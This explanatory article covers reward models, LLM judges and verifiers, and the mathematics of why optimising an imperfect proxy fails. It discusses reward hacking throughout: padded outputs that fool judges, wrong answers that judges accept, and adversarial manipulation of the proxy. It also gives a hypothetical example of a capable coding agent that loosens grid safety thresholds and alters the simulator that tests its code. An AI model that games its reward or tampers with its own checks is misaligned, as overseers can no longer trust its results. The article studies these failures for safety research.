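# The gap between learned reward models and true objectives, and why learned judges fail under optimisation

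## Reward models, judges, verifiers and the proxy gap

After a language model has learned to predict text, developers usually train it further by reinforcement learning. The model produces outputs, some procedure scores them, and training adjusts the model's parameters to make high-scoring outputs more likely. The model being trained is called the *policy*, and it assigns a probability to each possible output given a prompt. The *true objective*, or *gold reward*, is what the developers want from the model, such as a useful reply, a correct solution, or a program that does what the user needed. Nobody can compute the true objective for an arbitrary output, so training optimises a substitute, the *proxy reward*. The proxy often comes from a second trained model, a *learned judge*, which predicts what people or a better evaluator would approve.

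Learned judges make mistakes, and training reinforces an overrated output just as it reinforces a good one. The policy then earns a high score through the judge's errors, which researchers call *reward hacking*. This is a case of Goodhart's law, commonly stated as "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure" (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022, *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*).

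### Fitting a reward model to comparisons

A *reward model* takes a prompt and an output and returns a number. The standard method for training and using one comes from OpenAI's InstructGPT project. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes its three steps. First, people write example replies, and a language model learns to imitate them. Second, labellers rank several of the model's outputs for the same prompt, and the researchers train a reward model on the rankings. Third, reinforcement learning trains the language model to produce outputs that the reward model scores higher. This procedure is called *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, or RLHF.

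The labellers in step two only say which output they prefer. To get from preferences to numbers, the method relies on the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of pairwise comparisons from 1952 that *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) presents as a simple and widely used choice. If the reward model gives outputs A and B the scores r(A) and r(B), the predicted probability that a labeller prefers A is

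P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

If output A scores 2.0 and output B scores 0.5, the difference is 1.5, and the formula gives a probability of 0.82 that the labeller prefers A. Training minimises the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the labeller's choice. That loss is 0.20 if the labeller picked A and 1.70 if the labeller picked B, so a surprising choice moves the scores much more than an expected one. The InstructGPT team showed labellers between four and nine outputs at a time (nine outputs make 36 pairs) for about 33,000 prompts.

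The formula uses only the difference between scores, so adding the same constant to every score would fit the data equally well, and a reward model has no natural zero. The InstructGPT team set one by shifting the scores until the human-written replies averaged zero. Their data were also limited, since labellers agreed with one another about 73% of the time and most of the outputs they compared came from the model before reinforcement learning. In the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert concludes that even a nearly perfectly trained reward model is at best correlated with how well the language model serves its users.

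### Prompting a language model to grade

Instead of training a reward model, a developer can ask an existing language model to grade answers. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) was the first systematic study of this approach. It described three formats, in which the judge picks the better of two answers, scores a single answer, or grades an answer using a reference solution. GPT-4, then the strongest judge, agreed with human preferences more than 80% of the time, about as often as people agreed with each other.

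They also found systematic errors. When they padded a numbered list with reworded copies of its own items, two of their three judges preferred the padded version in 91% of cases. On a small set of maths questions, GPT-4 passed a wrong answer as correct in 14 of 20 trials, but in only 3 of 20 when the prompt included a reference solution. These models are long obsolete, but reference answers have repeatedly proved useful in later work.

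A typical evaluation prompt today, like the one in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), asks for a step-by-step analysis and then an integer from 1 to 10. Training prompts can be much simpler. In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, Wang (2026) gave the judge a maths problem, a proposed solution and one question: "Is the final answer of this solution correct? Answer Yes or No." Wang calculated the reward by converting the difference between the judge's raw scores for "Yes" and "No" to a number between 0 and 1. In one problem from these runs, three children draw 5, 8 and 28 pictures. The policy's solution gets each of those numbers right but adds them up to 31 instead of 41. A 7-billion-parameter judge scored this solution at 0.82 and so accepted it. A bad output that a judge or verifier accepts is a *false positive*.

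Training on an AI judge's verdicts is called *reinforcement learning from AI feedback*, or RLAIF. There are several ways to turn verdicts into a reward. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) queried the judge eight times per solution and averaged the votes, so six acceptances gave a reward of 0.75. For open-ended tasks, developers often write a rubric, a list of weighted criteria, and the judge decides each criterion separately. In *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Northcutt and colleagues (2026) scored answers to medical questions by adding the weights of all criteria met and dividing by the sum of the positive weights. Suppose a rubric gives 5 points for advising urgent care, 3 for asking about current medication and −2 for inventing a dosage. A reply that advises urgent care but invents a dosage gets (5 − 2)/8, or 0.375.

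At least one leading laboratory has moved from fitted reward models to graders of this second type. According to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), DeepSeek stopped using scalar reward models on hard-to-verify tasks. Instead, the policy itself grades outputs against rubrics, and reinforcement learning improves its grading along with its other skills. For easy-to-verify tasks, DeepSeek uses rules and test cases.

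### Answer checkers, unit tests and proof checkers

A *verifier* is any procedure that accepts or rejects an output, and many verifiers contain no trained model. An answer checker compares the final answer with a stored one. In *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026), the reward is 1 if the two are equivalent and 0 otherwise. A verifier that runs the output is *execution-based*. Unit tests, for example, run a program on chosen inputs and compare the results with the expected ones. A *formal verifier*, such as the kernel of the proof assistant Lean, accepts a proof only if every step follows from the rules of its logic. Training on verdicts like these is called *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards*, or RLVR. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes it as the RLHF objective with the reward model replaced.

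An answer checker would reject the solution that ended in 31, however smoothly it read. Tone, length and confidence don't affect a mechanical verifier's result. But somebody has to supply a reference answer, a test suite or a formal statement, and the verifier checks only against that. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) points out that a checker of final answers gives a lucky guess the same reward as a sound derivation. A test suite passes a program that works only on the tested inputs. Lean's kernel certifies the theorem as written, which may differ from the one the mathematician intended. Mechanical verifiers are therefore proxies too, and the definition of the proxy gap below applies to them unchanged.

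The two families also partly overlap. When a mathematical answer is a set, an interval or a long expression, a rule-based program can fail to recognise that two correct forms are equivalent. *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026) reports training runs with both rule-based and model-based verifiers, in which a strong model-based verifier became highly important once the answers were harder to check. A language model that compares an answer with a reference is still a learned judge, though its task is easier than judging correctness without a reference.

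### Best-of-n, PPO and GRPO

*Optimisation pressure* is how strongly a process selects outputs for proxy reward. The simplest such process is *best-of-n*, which draws n outputs from the policy, scores them and keeps the highest-scoring one, without changing any parameters. A larger n applies more pressure and makes the sample more likely to include an output that the judge badly overrates.

Reinforcement learning changes the policy itself. InstructGPT did this with proximal policy optimisation (PPO). For each output, PPO computes an *advantage*, which is roughly the reward minus the reward expected for that prompt. A separate network, the value model, estimates the expected reward. PPO then makes outputs with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. It clips the change in probability so that a single update cannot move the policy far.

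Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced, does without the value model. It samples a group of outputs for the same prompt and uses the group as its own yardstick. With rewards r₁, r₂ and so on, output i gets the advantage

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

If a judge accepts two of eight solutions with reward 1 and rejects the other six with reward 0, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each accepted solution has an advantage of +1.73 and each rejected one has −0.58. If one of the accepted solutions is wrong, training reinforces it as strongly as the correct one.

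If the judge accepts only one of the eight, that solution's advantage rises to +2.65. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* notes that dividing by the standard deviation gives extra weight to prompts on which nearly all outputs succeed or nearly all fail. This looks like a problem when the judge is fallible, because on a problem too hard for the policy, the lone accepted solution may well be a false positive, and it would then be among the most strongly reinforced in the batch.

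The formula also cancels some of the judge's errors. If a judge overrates all the solutions to a prompt by the same amount, subtracting the mean removes the error and leaves every advantage unchanged. Only errors that favour one solution over another affect training.

### KL divergence as a measure of pressure

One can measure pressure by counting samples or training steps. Researchers often prefer to measure how far the policy has moved, using the *KL divergence* between the trained policy π and the starting policy π₀:

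KL(π ‖ π₀) = average of log(π(y) / π₀(y)) over outputs y drawn from π

The divergence is measured in nats because it uses the natural logarithm, and it is zero when the two policies are identical. At 3 nats, the trained policy's outputs are, on a geometric average, about twenty times more likely under that policy than under the starting policy.

For best-of-n, the KL divergence from the starting policy is log n − (n − 1)/n, so it doesn't have to be measured. The derivation uses u, the fraction of the starting policy's outputs that have a lower proxy reward than a given output y. For a single random output, u is spread evenly between 0 and 1. For the best of n, its density is n·uⁿ⁻¹, which is also the ratio π(y)/π₀(y). The KL divergence is the average of the logarithm of this ratio over best-of-n outputs, or log n plus (n − 1) times the average of log u, which is −1/n. With n = 1000, the formula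 gives 6.91 − 1.00, or about 5.9 nats. The divergence grows slowly with n, and Gao and colleagues reached only about 10 nats at n = 60,000.

*Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) proved that the formula, which papers had treated as exact for years, is an upper bound. Its counterexample is a model with two equally likely outputs, for which the true divergence cannot exceed log 2 (about 0.69 nats) for any n. The formula is nearly exact when the n samples are unlikely to include the same output twice, which should usually hold for long texts.

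RLHF normally also subtracts a multiple of the KL divergence from the reward, which keeps the policy close to the outputs on which the reward model learned its scores. But KL is a reliable measure of optimisation only within a single method. Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning uses far more KL than best-of-n for the same gain in reward, and they warn against using it to compare how much the two methods optimise. A small, targeted change to the policy can alter behaviour a great deal while adding little KL, and changes that add a lot of KL can be irrelevant to the reward.

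### The proxy gap, overoptimisation and judge drift

The *proxy gap* of a policy π, in the form that Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, gives it, is

g(π) = E[proxy reward] − E[gold reward]

where both expectations run over the prompts and over the outputs that π currently produces. A positive gap means that the scorer overrates the policy. (Wang, Tian and colleagues define the gap for a single output and with the opposite sign.) The dependence on π matters most here, since a judge has a different gap for every policy and a new one after every update.

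When the score is a plain accept or reject, the gap equals the acceptance rate minus the accuracy. This is the same as the share of outputs that are wrong but accepted minus the share that are right but rejected. In one experiment, Wang trained a small policy against a 3-billion-parameter judge on school arithmetic problems. Of the policy's answers to held-out problems, the judge initially accepted 57%, and 33% were correct. After 150 steps it accepted 91%, and 25% were correct, so the gap grew from 0.24 to 0.66. Training caused only the 0.42 increase, since the other 0.24 was there before the first step. For this reason, Wahi suggests also reporting the change from the starting policy.

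Reward model scores need to be normalised before gold scores are subtracted from proxy scores, because their zero point and unit are arbitrary. Adding 10 to every proxy score increases the gap by 10, yet best-of-n would still select the same outputs. Gao and colleagues therefore shifted every reward model so that the starting policy averaged zero, scaled the gold scores to a variance of one, and rescaled the proxy scores to fit the gold model's preferences. The gap then starts at zero by construction, so only its growth is informative. Gaps of 0.5 in two different studies are therefore not necessarily comparable.

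*Overoptimisation* is the regime in which gold reward falls as proxy reward rises. It is narrower than the proxy gap, which can also widen when proxy reward rises and true quality stays flat. In the best-known experiments, gold reward first rises and then falls, and only the fall counts as overoptimisation.

*Judge drift* is the fall in a fixed judge's accuracy as the policy's outputs change. For example, a judge might catch wrong solutions with clumsy arithmetic but miss those that read smoothly. If one wrong solution in ten reads smoothly, the judge catches 90% of wrong solutions. Training rewards the smooth ones, and once they make up nine in ten wrong solutions, the judge catches only 10%, even though its verdict on any given solution is the same as before. Kenton and colleagues measure reward hacking by freezing the judge and tracking the correlation between its verdicts and the truth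 during training. They use a coefficient that is less sensitive than accuracy to the changing share of correct answers. In setups like DeepSeek-V4's, the judge learns along with the policy, so drift is mixed with real changes in the judge, and the two need to be accounted for separately.

A judge's error rate on a fixed test set measures its performance on one sample of outputs, typically collected before training began. Plesner and colleagues, who screened 52 candidate judges on a fixed set of responses, say that such scores do not characterise the errors that arise as the policy changes. Two judges with equal scores may fail on different outputs, and it matters a lot how easily the policy can produce the outputs that fool each judge.

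Overfitting is a different problem from overoptimisation. An overfitted model does well on its training problems and worse on new ones, under the same measure. In overoptimisation, as Lambert explains, the policy gets better at the proxy on new prompts as well as old ones, but the proxy is the wrong measure. More training prompts help with overfitting but may do nothing for overoptimisation. The two can occur separately, even within one experiment. Kenton and colleagues found a smaller difference between training and validation reward with an AI judge than with an answer checker, though it was the judge that the policy learned to fool.

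### Do learned judges fail faster?

Some developers have acted on the belief that learned judges lose accuracy under optimisation pressure faster than mechanical verifiers do. The DeepSeek-R1 team, for example, used no neural reward model in its reasoning experiments. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), which reconstructs how research projects developed, quotes the team's reason: such a model "may suffer from reward hacking in the large-scale reinforcement learning process".

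A fair test of the claim would use the same tasks, starting policy and amount of optimisation pressure for both scorers, and would measure correctness independently of both. Kenton and colleagues come close to meeting the first three conditions. They trained the same policy on the same maths problems, once against a frozen judge and once against an answer checker. With the judge, reward kept rising while accuracy fell. But they measured accuracy by matching the reference answer, which is also what the answer checker rewards. The checker's gap is therefore zero by definition, and a correct number at the end of a nonsensical derivation counts as a success in both runs. Measuring how fast a mechanical verifier fails requires a stricter standard than its own, such as extra tests that the policy never trained on, or a person who reads the code.

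## What the mathematics says about optimising an imperfect score

The simplest model of a fallible judge adds random noise to the gold reward. This explains why proxy reward rises faster than real quality, but not why real quality would fall. For real quality to fall, the judge's errors must have more structure than random noise, and most of the theory is about which structures are dangerous.

### Selection under noise

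Let G be the gold reward of a random output from the starting policy and X the judge's error, so that the proxy reward is P = G + X. Suppose that G is normal with mean 0 and variance 1, and that X is independent of G and normal with mean 0 and variance σ². The joint density of a gold reward g and a score p is then proportional to

exp(−g²/2 − (p − g)²/(2σ²))

For a fixed p the exponent is quadratic in g, so G is still normal, and its mean is the value of g at which the exponent peaks. Setting the derivative to zero gives g = (p − g)/σ², and therefore

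E[G | P = p] = p/(1 + σ²)

If the noise variance σ² is 3, three quarters of the variance in the scores is noise, the correlation between proxy and gold reward is 1/√(1 + σ²) = 0.5, and the expected gold reward of an output is a quarter of its score. The highest of 1,000 normal draws lies on average 3.24 standard deviations above the mean. Since the proxy has a standard deviation of 2, the winner of best-of-1000 scores 6.48 on average, of which 1.62 is gold reward and 4.86 is noise. The winner is therefore 3.24 standard deviations above the mean on the proxy and 1.62 above it on gold reward. In *Proof-Carrying Cognition*, Reddy M and Karmakar (2026) prove that, in general for this model, the winner's expected gold reward equals the correlation times its expected proxy score when both are measured in standard deviations.

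A noisy judge whose scores have a correlation of 0.5 with gold reward needs nearly 3,000 samples to match what a perfect judge achieves by picking the best of 16. The expected maximum score grows only as √(2 ln n) with the number of samples n, so going from a thousand samples to a million raises the winner's gold reward from 1.62 to only 2.43 with this judge.

But gold reward never falls in this model. The expression p/(1 + σ²) increases with p for every σ, so harder selection always brings better outputs, though the improvement slows. This holds for any distribution of gold reward, provided the error is normal and independent of it. The proxy gap widens without limit, but there is no overoptimisation. As Reddy M and Karmakar acknowledge, the model predicts a slower climb rather than the decline that Gao and colleagues measured.

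It also fits real judges poorly, even during the climb. In a synthetic programming task, Reddy M and Karmakar found that a judge with a measured correlation of about 0.50 achieved only 0.32 of a perfect verifier's value at n = 4096. Some language-model judges with a correlation of about 0.12 achieved 0.74 of that value at n = 32, because they ranked the top candidates well. Correlation is averaged over all outputs, so it can miss how well a judge orders the few at the top, which is what matters for selection.

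### Four kinds of Goodhart effect

Manheim and Garrabrant sort the ways a proxy can fail into four kinds. *Embedded Agency* (2019), an overview of open problems in the theory of agents, discusses these four kinds.

The noise model is the *regressional* kind, in which selecting for an imperfect proxy also selects for luck. *Embedded Agency* describes this kind as apparently the easiest to beat, since Bayes' rule gives the right discount. But the discount is of limited help in best-of-n. If the judge is equally noisy on every output, discounting all the scores by the same factor corrects our expectations of quality but doesn't change which output scores highest.

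In the *extremal* kind, optimisation pushes outputs outside the range where the proxy and the goal were correlated. This is harder to anticipate because behaviour can change sharply beyond that range.

The *causal* kind arises when a feature correlates with quality but doesn't cause it. Gao and colleagues give the example of length. Informative answers tend to be long, so a reward model may learn to reward length, and selection then yields longer answers that are no better.

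In the *adversarial* kind, the policy actively manipulates the proxy. Gao and colleagues did not expect this from the models of 2022, and warned that their measured curves might stop applying once models could do it.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, call Goodhart's law *weak* when over-optimising the measure is useless for the true goal and *strong* when it is harmful. They prove that which form applies depends on the tail of the discrepancy between the measure and the goal, meaning how often very large errors occur.

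### Heavy-tailed errors and the KL penalty

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) worked out in *Catastrophic Goodhart* when RLHF's KL penalty can keep a policy from exploiting the judge's errors. They write proxy reward as gold reward plus error, as above, but allow non-normal distributions. A distribution is *heavy-tailed* if, as t grows, the chance of a value above t shrinks more slowly than any exponential e^(−at) with a > 0. Power laws are heavy-tailed, while normal and exponential distributions are light-tailed.

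Their first theorem takes any heavy-tailed distribution of scores, any target M and any KL budget ε, and shows that some other distribution has a mean above M and a KL divergence below ε. The proof picks a high threshold t and raises the total probability of scores above t to c/t, for a constant c. Those scores all exceed t, so they add at least about c to the mean. The cost in KL is roughly

(c/t) × log((c/t) / original probability of a score above t)

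If this original probability is t⁻³ and c = 10, then at t = 10,000 the new policy produces such outputs one time in a thousand instead of one in a trillion, and its KL divergence from the original policy is about 0.02 nats. At t = 1,000,000 the gain in average score is the same and the divergence falls to 0.0003 nats. With an exponential tail, where the original probability is e⁻ᵗ, the divergence would stay near 10 nats at both thresholds.

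A separate theorem extends the construction to language models, whose reward depends only on the finished text. If gold reward is light-tailed, a policy with almost no KL divergence from the starting policy must also have almost the same average gold reward. Such a policy can still reach arbitrarily high proxy reward with almost no true gain, which Kwa and colleagues call *catastrophic Goodhart*. In El-Mhamdi and Hoang's terms, this is a weak failure because the policy ends up no better or worse than it started.

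If the errors are light-tailed and independent of gold reward, and gold reward has no upper limit, the gold reward of the best policy under the KL penalty grows without bound as the penalty weakens. Under slightly stronger assumptions, heavy-tailed and light-tailed errors differ in the same way if one drops the KL penalty and instead keeps only the outputs that score above a rising threshold.

The outcome therefore depends largely on the shape of the tail, which can be measured. Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models, one with 1.4 billion parameters and one, Starling, with 7 billion. Starling's scores on 16,000 texts from a chat model looked approximately normal. Its scores on random strings of tokens were ambiguous, though consistent with a light tail. They then searched for strings that Starling scored unusually highly. A policy that produced the best of these 1% of the time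 would need about 13 nats of KL divergence to raise its average reward by only about 0.02. The search covered a tiny part of the possible inputs, and light-tailed scores suggest light-tailed errors but do not prove them. A judge that returns a number between 0 and 1, as many prompted graders do, cannot have heavy-tailed scores, because its scores are bounded.

That leaves independence, and here real judges almost certainly fail. If errors were both light-tailed and independent, gold reward should have kept rising in the experiments of Gao and colleagues. Kwa and colleagues think it fell because the errors depended on quality: outputs that trigger large errors tend to have features that people dislike. (They also allow that OpenAI's reward models may have had heavier tails than the open ones.)

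A judge can be right on average at every level of quality and still fail under optimisation. Kwa and colleagues show this with a judge that is noisy only on middling outputs. In a harsher variant, gold reward is standard normal, and the judge scores above-average outputs exactly but adds zero-mean normal noise with a standard deviation of 2 to the scores of below-average ones. The average gold reward is 0.72 among outputs that score above 1 but −0.22 among those that score above 3, because at that level poor outputs with lucky scores are much more common than excellent ones. Learned judges may well follow this pattern, since their training data contains few examples of the odd outputs that optimisation finds.

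### Why gold reward can rise first and fall later

*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Hayman and colleagues, 2024) explains the rise and fall geometrically, with no randomness in the judge. It represents a policy by how often the policy takes each action in each situation. Average reward is then a linear function of the policy, and the possible policies fill a flat-sided shape called a polytope.

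With one prompt and three possible answers, the possible policies form a triangle, and each corner is a policy that always gives the same answer. Suppose a garbled answer has gold reward 0 and proxy reward 0, a plain correct answer has 1 and 0.8, and a padded answer has 0.4 and 1. A policy that starts in the centre gives each answer a third of the time and has an average gold reward of 0.47.

Moving probability from garbled answers to the other two kinds raises proxy reward fastest. Gold reward rises to 0.67 along this path, until garbled answers reach probability zero and the path hits a side of the triangle. After that, the only way to raise the proxy is to move along that side, replacing plain answers with padded ones, and gold reward falls to 0.40.

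In general, gold reward rises at first whenever the angle between the two rewards is below 90 degrees (it is 48 degrees in the triangle). The optimisation path turns each time it hits a boundary, and each turn may send it in a direction that lowers gold reward. This is more likely with more optimisation, because the path meets more boundaries, and less likely when the angle is smaller.

To see how often this happens, Karwowski and colleagues ran about 30,000 tests in small artificial environments such as grids and trees, with randomly generated rewards. In 19.3% of them, gold reward rose and then fell. Because the rewards were random, this figure shouldn't be read as a failure rate for trained judges. They also derived a rule that, given an upper limit on the angle, stops training once the proxy reward gained per unit of movement drops below a threshold. The rule prevented every decline,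 but on average it lost between 10% and 44% of the attainable reward, depending on the environment.

The result assumes that the learned and true rewards point in different directions and that the space of policies is bounded. Language models satisfy both assumptions, the second because probabilities cannot be negative. Developers do not know the angle between the two rewards. They could estimate an upper limit on it from expert judgements, but the guarantee no longer holds if that limit is too low.

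The same picture explains an impossibility result in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022). The paper calls a pair of reward functions *hackable* if some change of policy raises one and lowers the other. In the triangle, the lines of equal gold reward are straight, and so are the lines of equal proxy reward. Unless the two sets of lines are parallel, they cross, and near any crossing inside the triangle there are two policies that the rewards rank in opposite order. The theorem generalises this to any set of policies that contains a small open region. If a proxy is unhackable on such a set, then either it ranks all the policies exactly as the true reward does, or one of the two rewards is the same for every policy.

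Their cleaning robot example shows that whether a proxy is hackable depends on the set of policies available. The owner values a clean attic, bedroom and kitchen equally, but rewards the robot only for the attic and the bedroom. If the robot must either clean a room or not, with no randomness, this proxy is unhackable because no choice of rooms earns more proxy reward than another while being worth less to the owner. A proxy that counts only the attic is hackable, because cleaning the attic alone earns more proxy reward than cleaning the other two rooms, which is worth more. If the robot can act randomly, the attic-and-bedroom proxy is hackable too. A robot that cleans only the attic, 90% of the time, has a proxy reward of 0.9 and a true value of 0.9, while one that always cleans only the kitchen has a proxy reward of 0 and a true value of 1.

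Non-trivial unhackable proxies exist for finite sets of policies. (*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) makes a small correction to the original theorem, excluding sets whose policies all lie on one line.) But a language model assigns probabilities to outputs, and these can change by tiny amounts, so the impossibility result is the relevant one.

Real judges therefore meet the theorem's assumptions, but so do unit tests. The theorem rules out a perfect guarantee for almost any substitute for the true objective, so it gives no reason to expect learned judges to fail sooner than test suites. The definition counts any reversal, even a negligible one between two policies that training would never visit. Skalse and colleagues call it "arguably too strict" and stress that a hackable proxy need not lead to hacking in practice.

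### Objectives that leave something out

In the triangle example, the judge mis-scored something it measured. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) studies a proxy that is correct about everything it measures but incomplete. A person values several attributes of the world, all of which draw on shared resources, and the proxy includes only some of them.

Their example is a system that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. The true objective is the sum of these four attributes, and their squares can add up to at most 100. Suppose the attributes start at 3, 4, 5 and 7, a total of 19, and none can go below zero. If the proxy includes only revenue and engagement quality, its optimum puts those two at about 7.1 and the others at zero. The total falls to 14.1, whereas setting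 all four to 5 would give 20.

If an omitted attribute is above its minimum, the system can reduce it, use the freed resources to increase a measured attribute, and score higher. So if the process settles, every omitted attribute ends up at its minimum. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also show that the loss has no limit exactly when pushing any attribute to an extreme eventually does more harm than good and the omitted attributes can fall far enough.

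The result depends on the assumption that attributes compete for resources. An omitted attribute is safe if improving the score takes nothing away from it. For a language model, competition seems plausible in some cases, such as when an answer has a fixed length that the policy can fill with either caveats or confident claims, but it is less clear in others.

Some scorers fit the assumption of complete omission better than others. A reward model trained on comparisons of whole replies gives at least some weight to most things that labellers noticed, but it misses what they could not see, such as whether a cited source exists. A test suite gives no weight to readability, or to security if no test covers it, so this result applies to mechanical verifiers at least as directly as to learned judges. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also show that a person who keeps revising the proxy as resources shift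 can, in theory, avoid the loss.

### Why accuracy on the starting policy is not enough

Developers usually measure a judge's error on outputs like those of the starting policy. How much can that error grow after optimisation? Write ε for the root-mean-square error on the starting policy's outputs. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the average error on the outputs of a new policy π is at most

ε × √(average of (π/π₀)² over outputs of π₀)

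For best-of-n, the ratio π/π₀ is n·uⁿ⁻¹, as in the derivation of its KL divergence, and the average of its square is n²/(2n − 1). When n = 1000, the square root of that average is about 22, so the average error in the selected outputs can be about 22 times the error the developer measured.

A judge can come close to this limit. Suppose that gold reward is standard normal and the judge's score equals it, except that one output in a thousand, regardless of quality, contains a phrase that adds 10 points to the score. On the starting policy, the root-mean-square error is 0.32 and the correlation with gold reward is 0.95. The winner's average gold reward is 2.27 with best-of-100, where the phrase rarely turns up, but it falls to 1.37 with best-of-1000 and 0.89 with best-of-3000. It recovers at much larger n, because several outputs contain the phrase and selection picks the best of those. At n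 = 1000, this judge does worse than the noisy one with a correlation of 0.5, which reached 1.62. The average error in its chosen outputs is then 6.3, close to the maximum of 7.1 given by the inequality.

*The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (Fluri, Lang and colleagues, 2024) studies the problem for reinforcement learning in general and calls it an *error-regret mismatch*. Regret is the gold reward the policy loses by optimising the proxy instead of the true objective. The paper proves that a low enough expected error guarantees low regret. But for any fixed error level, there are realistic data distributions under which a reward model meets that level and still leads to a bad policy. Penalties that keep the policy near its starting point don't remove the problem in general.

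These two results are compatible because "low enough" depends on the rarest outputs. An error of 10 points on an output with probability q adds 10q to the average error, so the guarantee takes effect only when the average error is smaller than that. For long texts, q is extremely small. The best string Kwa and colleagues found in their search had a probability of about e^(−1340) under the chat model. No practical test set could show that a judge's average error is that low.

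*Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (2025) proves a related limit for methods that select among samples without further training. For these methods too, a small average error on the starting policy's outputs isn't enough. The policy also needs *coverage*, meaning that it already produces high-quality answers with reasonable probability.

In tasks with many steps, one wrong score can be enough to make optimisation fail. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) describes an agent that passes through an intermediate state on the way to a goal worth M. After reaching the goal, it must spend a very long time in an ordinary state before it can try again. The proxy is correct everywhere except that it gives a reward of M/20 for being in the intermediate state. An agent that maximises its average proxy reward stays in that state forever, because a small reward at every step gives a higher average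 than a large reward that comes very rarely.

These examples show why a useful definition of reward hacking should refer to the starting policy. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, require a proxy to have a positive correlation r with gold reward on the starting policy's behaviour. They call it hackable if optimising it leads to less gold reward than the starting policy had. The correlation requirement excludes absurd proxies, such as the negative of the true reward, and the comparison with the starting policy gives a natural threshold for failure. In the triangle, the correlation on the starting policy is 0.68 and optimisation lowers gold reward from 0.47 to 0.40, so the judge is hackable. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) adopts this definition and notes that it is less strict than the one from Skalse and colleagues.

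One example is a traffic simulator in which self-driving cars help to regulate the flow. Average speed is a sensible proxy for short journey times as long as people drive normally. A policy that maximises average speed parks cars across the on-ramps, so the motorway runs fast while everyone on the ramps waits indefinitely.

Laidlaw and colleagues also prove a lower bound on the true improvement. With both gains in standard deviations under the starting policy,

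gold gain ≥ (1/r) × (proxy gain − √((1 − r²) χ²))

Here χ² is the *chi-squared divergence*, the average of (π/π₀)² over the starting policy's outputs, minus 1. The result follows from splitting the proxy into r times gold reward plus a remainder uncorrelated with gold reward, then using the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality to limit how much the remainder can contribute.

Most real judges probably satisfy the one substantial assumption, a positive correlation at the start, but the guarantee soon stops holding as optimisation increases. For best-of-n with normally distributed scores and a correlation of 0.5, the bound guarantees some improvement only up to n = 5. With a correlation of 0.95, it does so until about n = 140. Beyond these limits, gold reward may still rise, as it does with pure noise, but correlation alone can't ensure it.

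The bound also suggests penalising chi-squared divergence instead of KL. The KL penalty on an output grows with the logarithm of π/π₀, while the chi-squared penalty grows with the ratio itself, so it penalises outputs that were almost impossible before training much more heavily. Laidlaw and colleagues compared the two in an RLHF experiment that used a larger reward model as the gold reward. The starting policy scored 16.4, and training without a penalty lowered the score to 9.2. With the best setting of each penalty, KL reached 16.8 and chi-squared 16.9, so nearly all the benefit came from using either penalty rather than from choosing chi-squared over KL.

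They also found that what the penalty compares matters in tasks with many steps. A policy that controls insulin can make almost the same choice as the starting policy at every moment and still let a patient's glucose drift far out of the healthy range. Penalising differences in the situations a policy reaches worked better there than penalising differences in its choices. This issue arises for agents that work over many steps, but not for single chatbot replies.

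### Fixed objectives and very capable agents

The results so far concern how far a policy moves. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) instead consider an agent that knows its environment and finds the true maximum of a fixed proxy. The proxy scores only outcomes, not the actions that lead to them. They ask how many bits of information about the designer's preferences such a proxy must contain for the result to be safe.

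A policy is safe if it does at least as well as a threshold v, which lies between the value of an untrained policy and the much lower value of a policy that skilfully maximises an arbitrary objective. An untrained policy is useless but mostly harmless. For example, a coding agent that manages a power grid would be unlikely to get a code change accepted if it acted at random. A highly competent agent rewarded for fewer recorded outages might loosen the safety thresholds that trigger shutdowns, and then alter the simulator that tests its code.

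Their main theorem gives the lower bound

information ≥ (1/p) × D(v, b)

where p is the highest probability, averaged over possible environments, with which a capable agent can bring about any one specific outcome. The number b is slightly above the value of maximising an arbitrary objective, and D is the KL divergence between two coins that land heads with probabilities v and b. The factor 1/p appears because the designer doesn't know in advance which outcomes will be attainable. Identifying one safe outcome is no use if the agent can't reach it, so the proxy has to cover about 1/p of them.

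Nobody knows the numbers that determine whether the bound is prohibitive. With p at one in a million, v = 0.5 and b = 0.01, it comes to about 2.3 million bits, less than the size of a typical photograph file. A ranking of nine outputs carries at most 18.5 bits, so InstructGPT's 33,000 or so prompts could have supplied up to 0.6 million bits. Marklund and colleagues consider far larger numbers. In their example, each outcome is a whole history of future observations, which might take terabytes to specify, and there would be millions or billions of such outcomes.

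The theorem also assumes that the rewards of different outcomes are statistically independent, so learning about one reveals nothing about the others. This is false for learned judges, which rely on people's reactions to some replies predicting their reactions to others. Marklund and colleagues extend the theorem to outcomes that fall into known groups, with the same reward inside each group, and argue that the amount of information required would still be very large. Their argument needs further assumptions about which outcomes are attainable, and they leave more realistic forms of generalisation to future work. Of all the results here, this one is furthest from today's judges and also from today's policies, which don't exactly maximise any reward.

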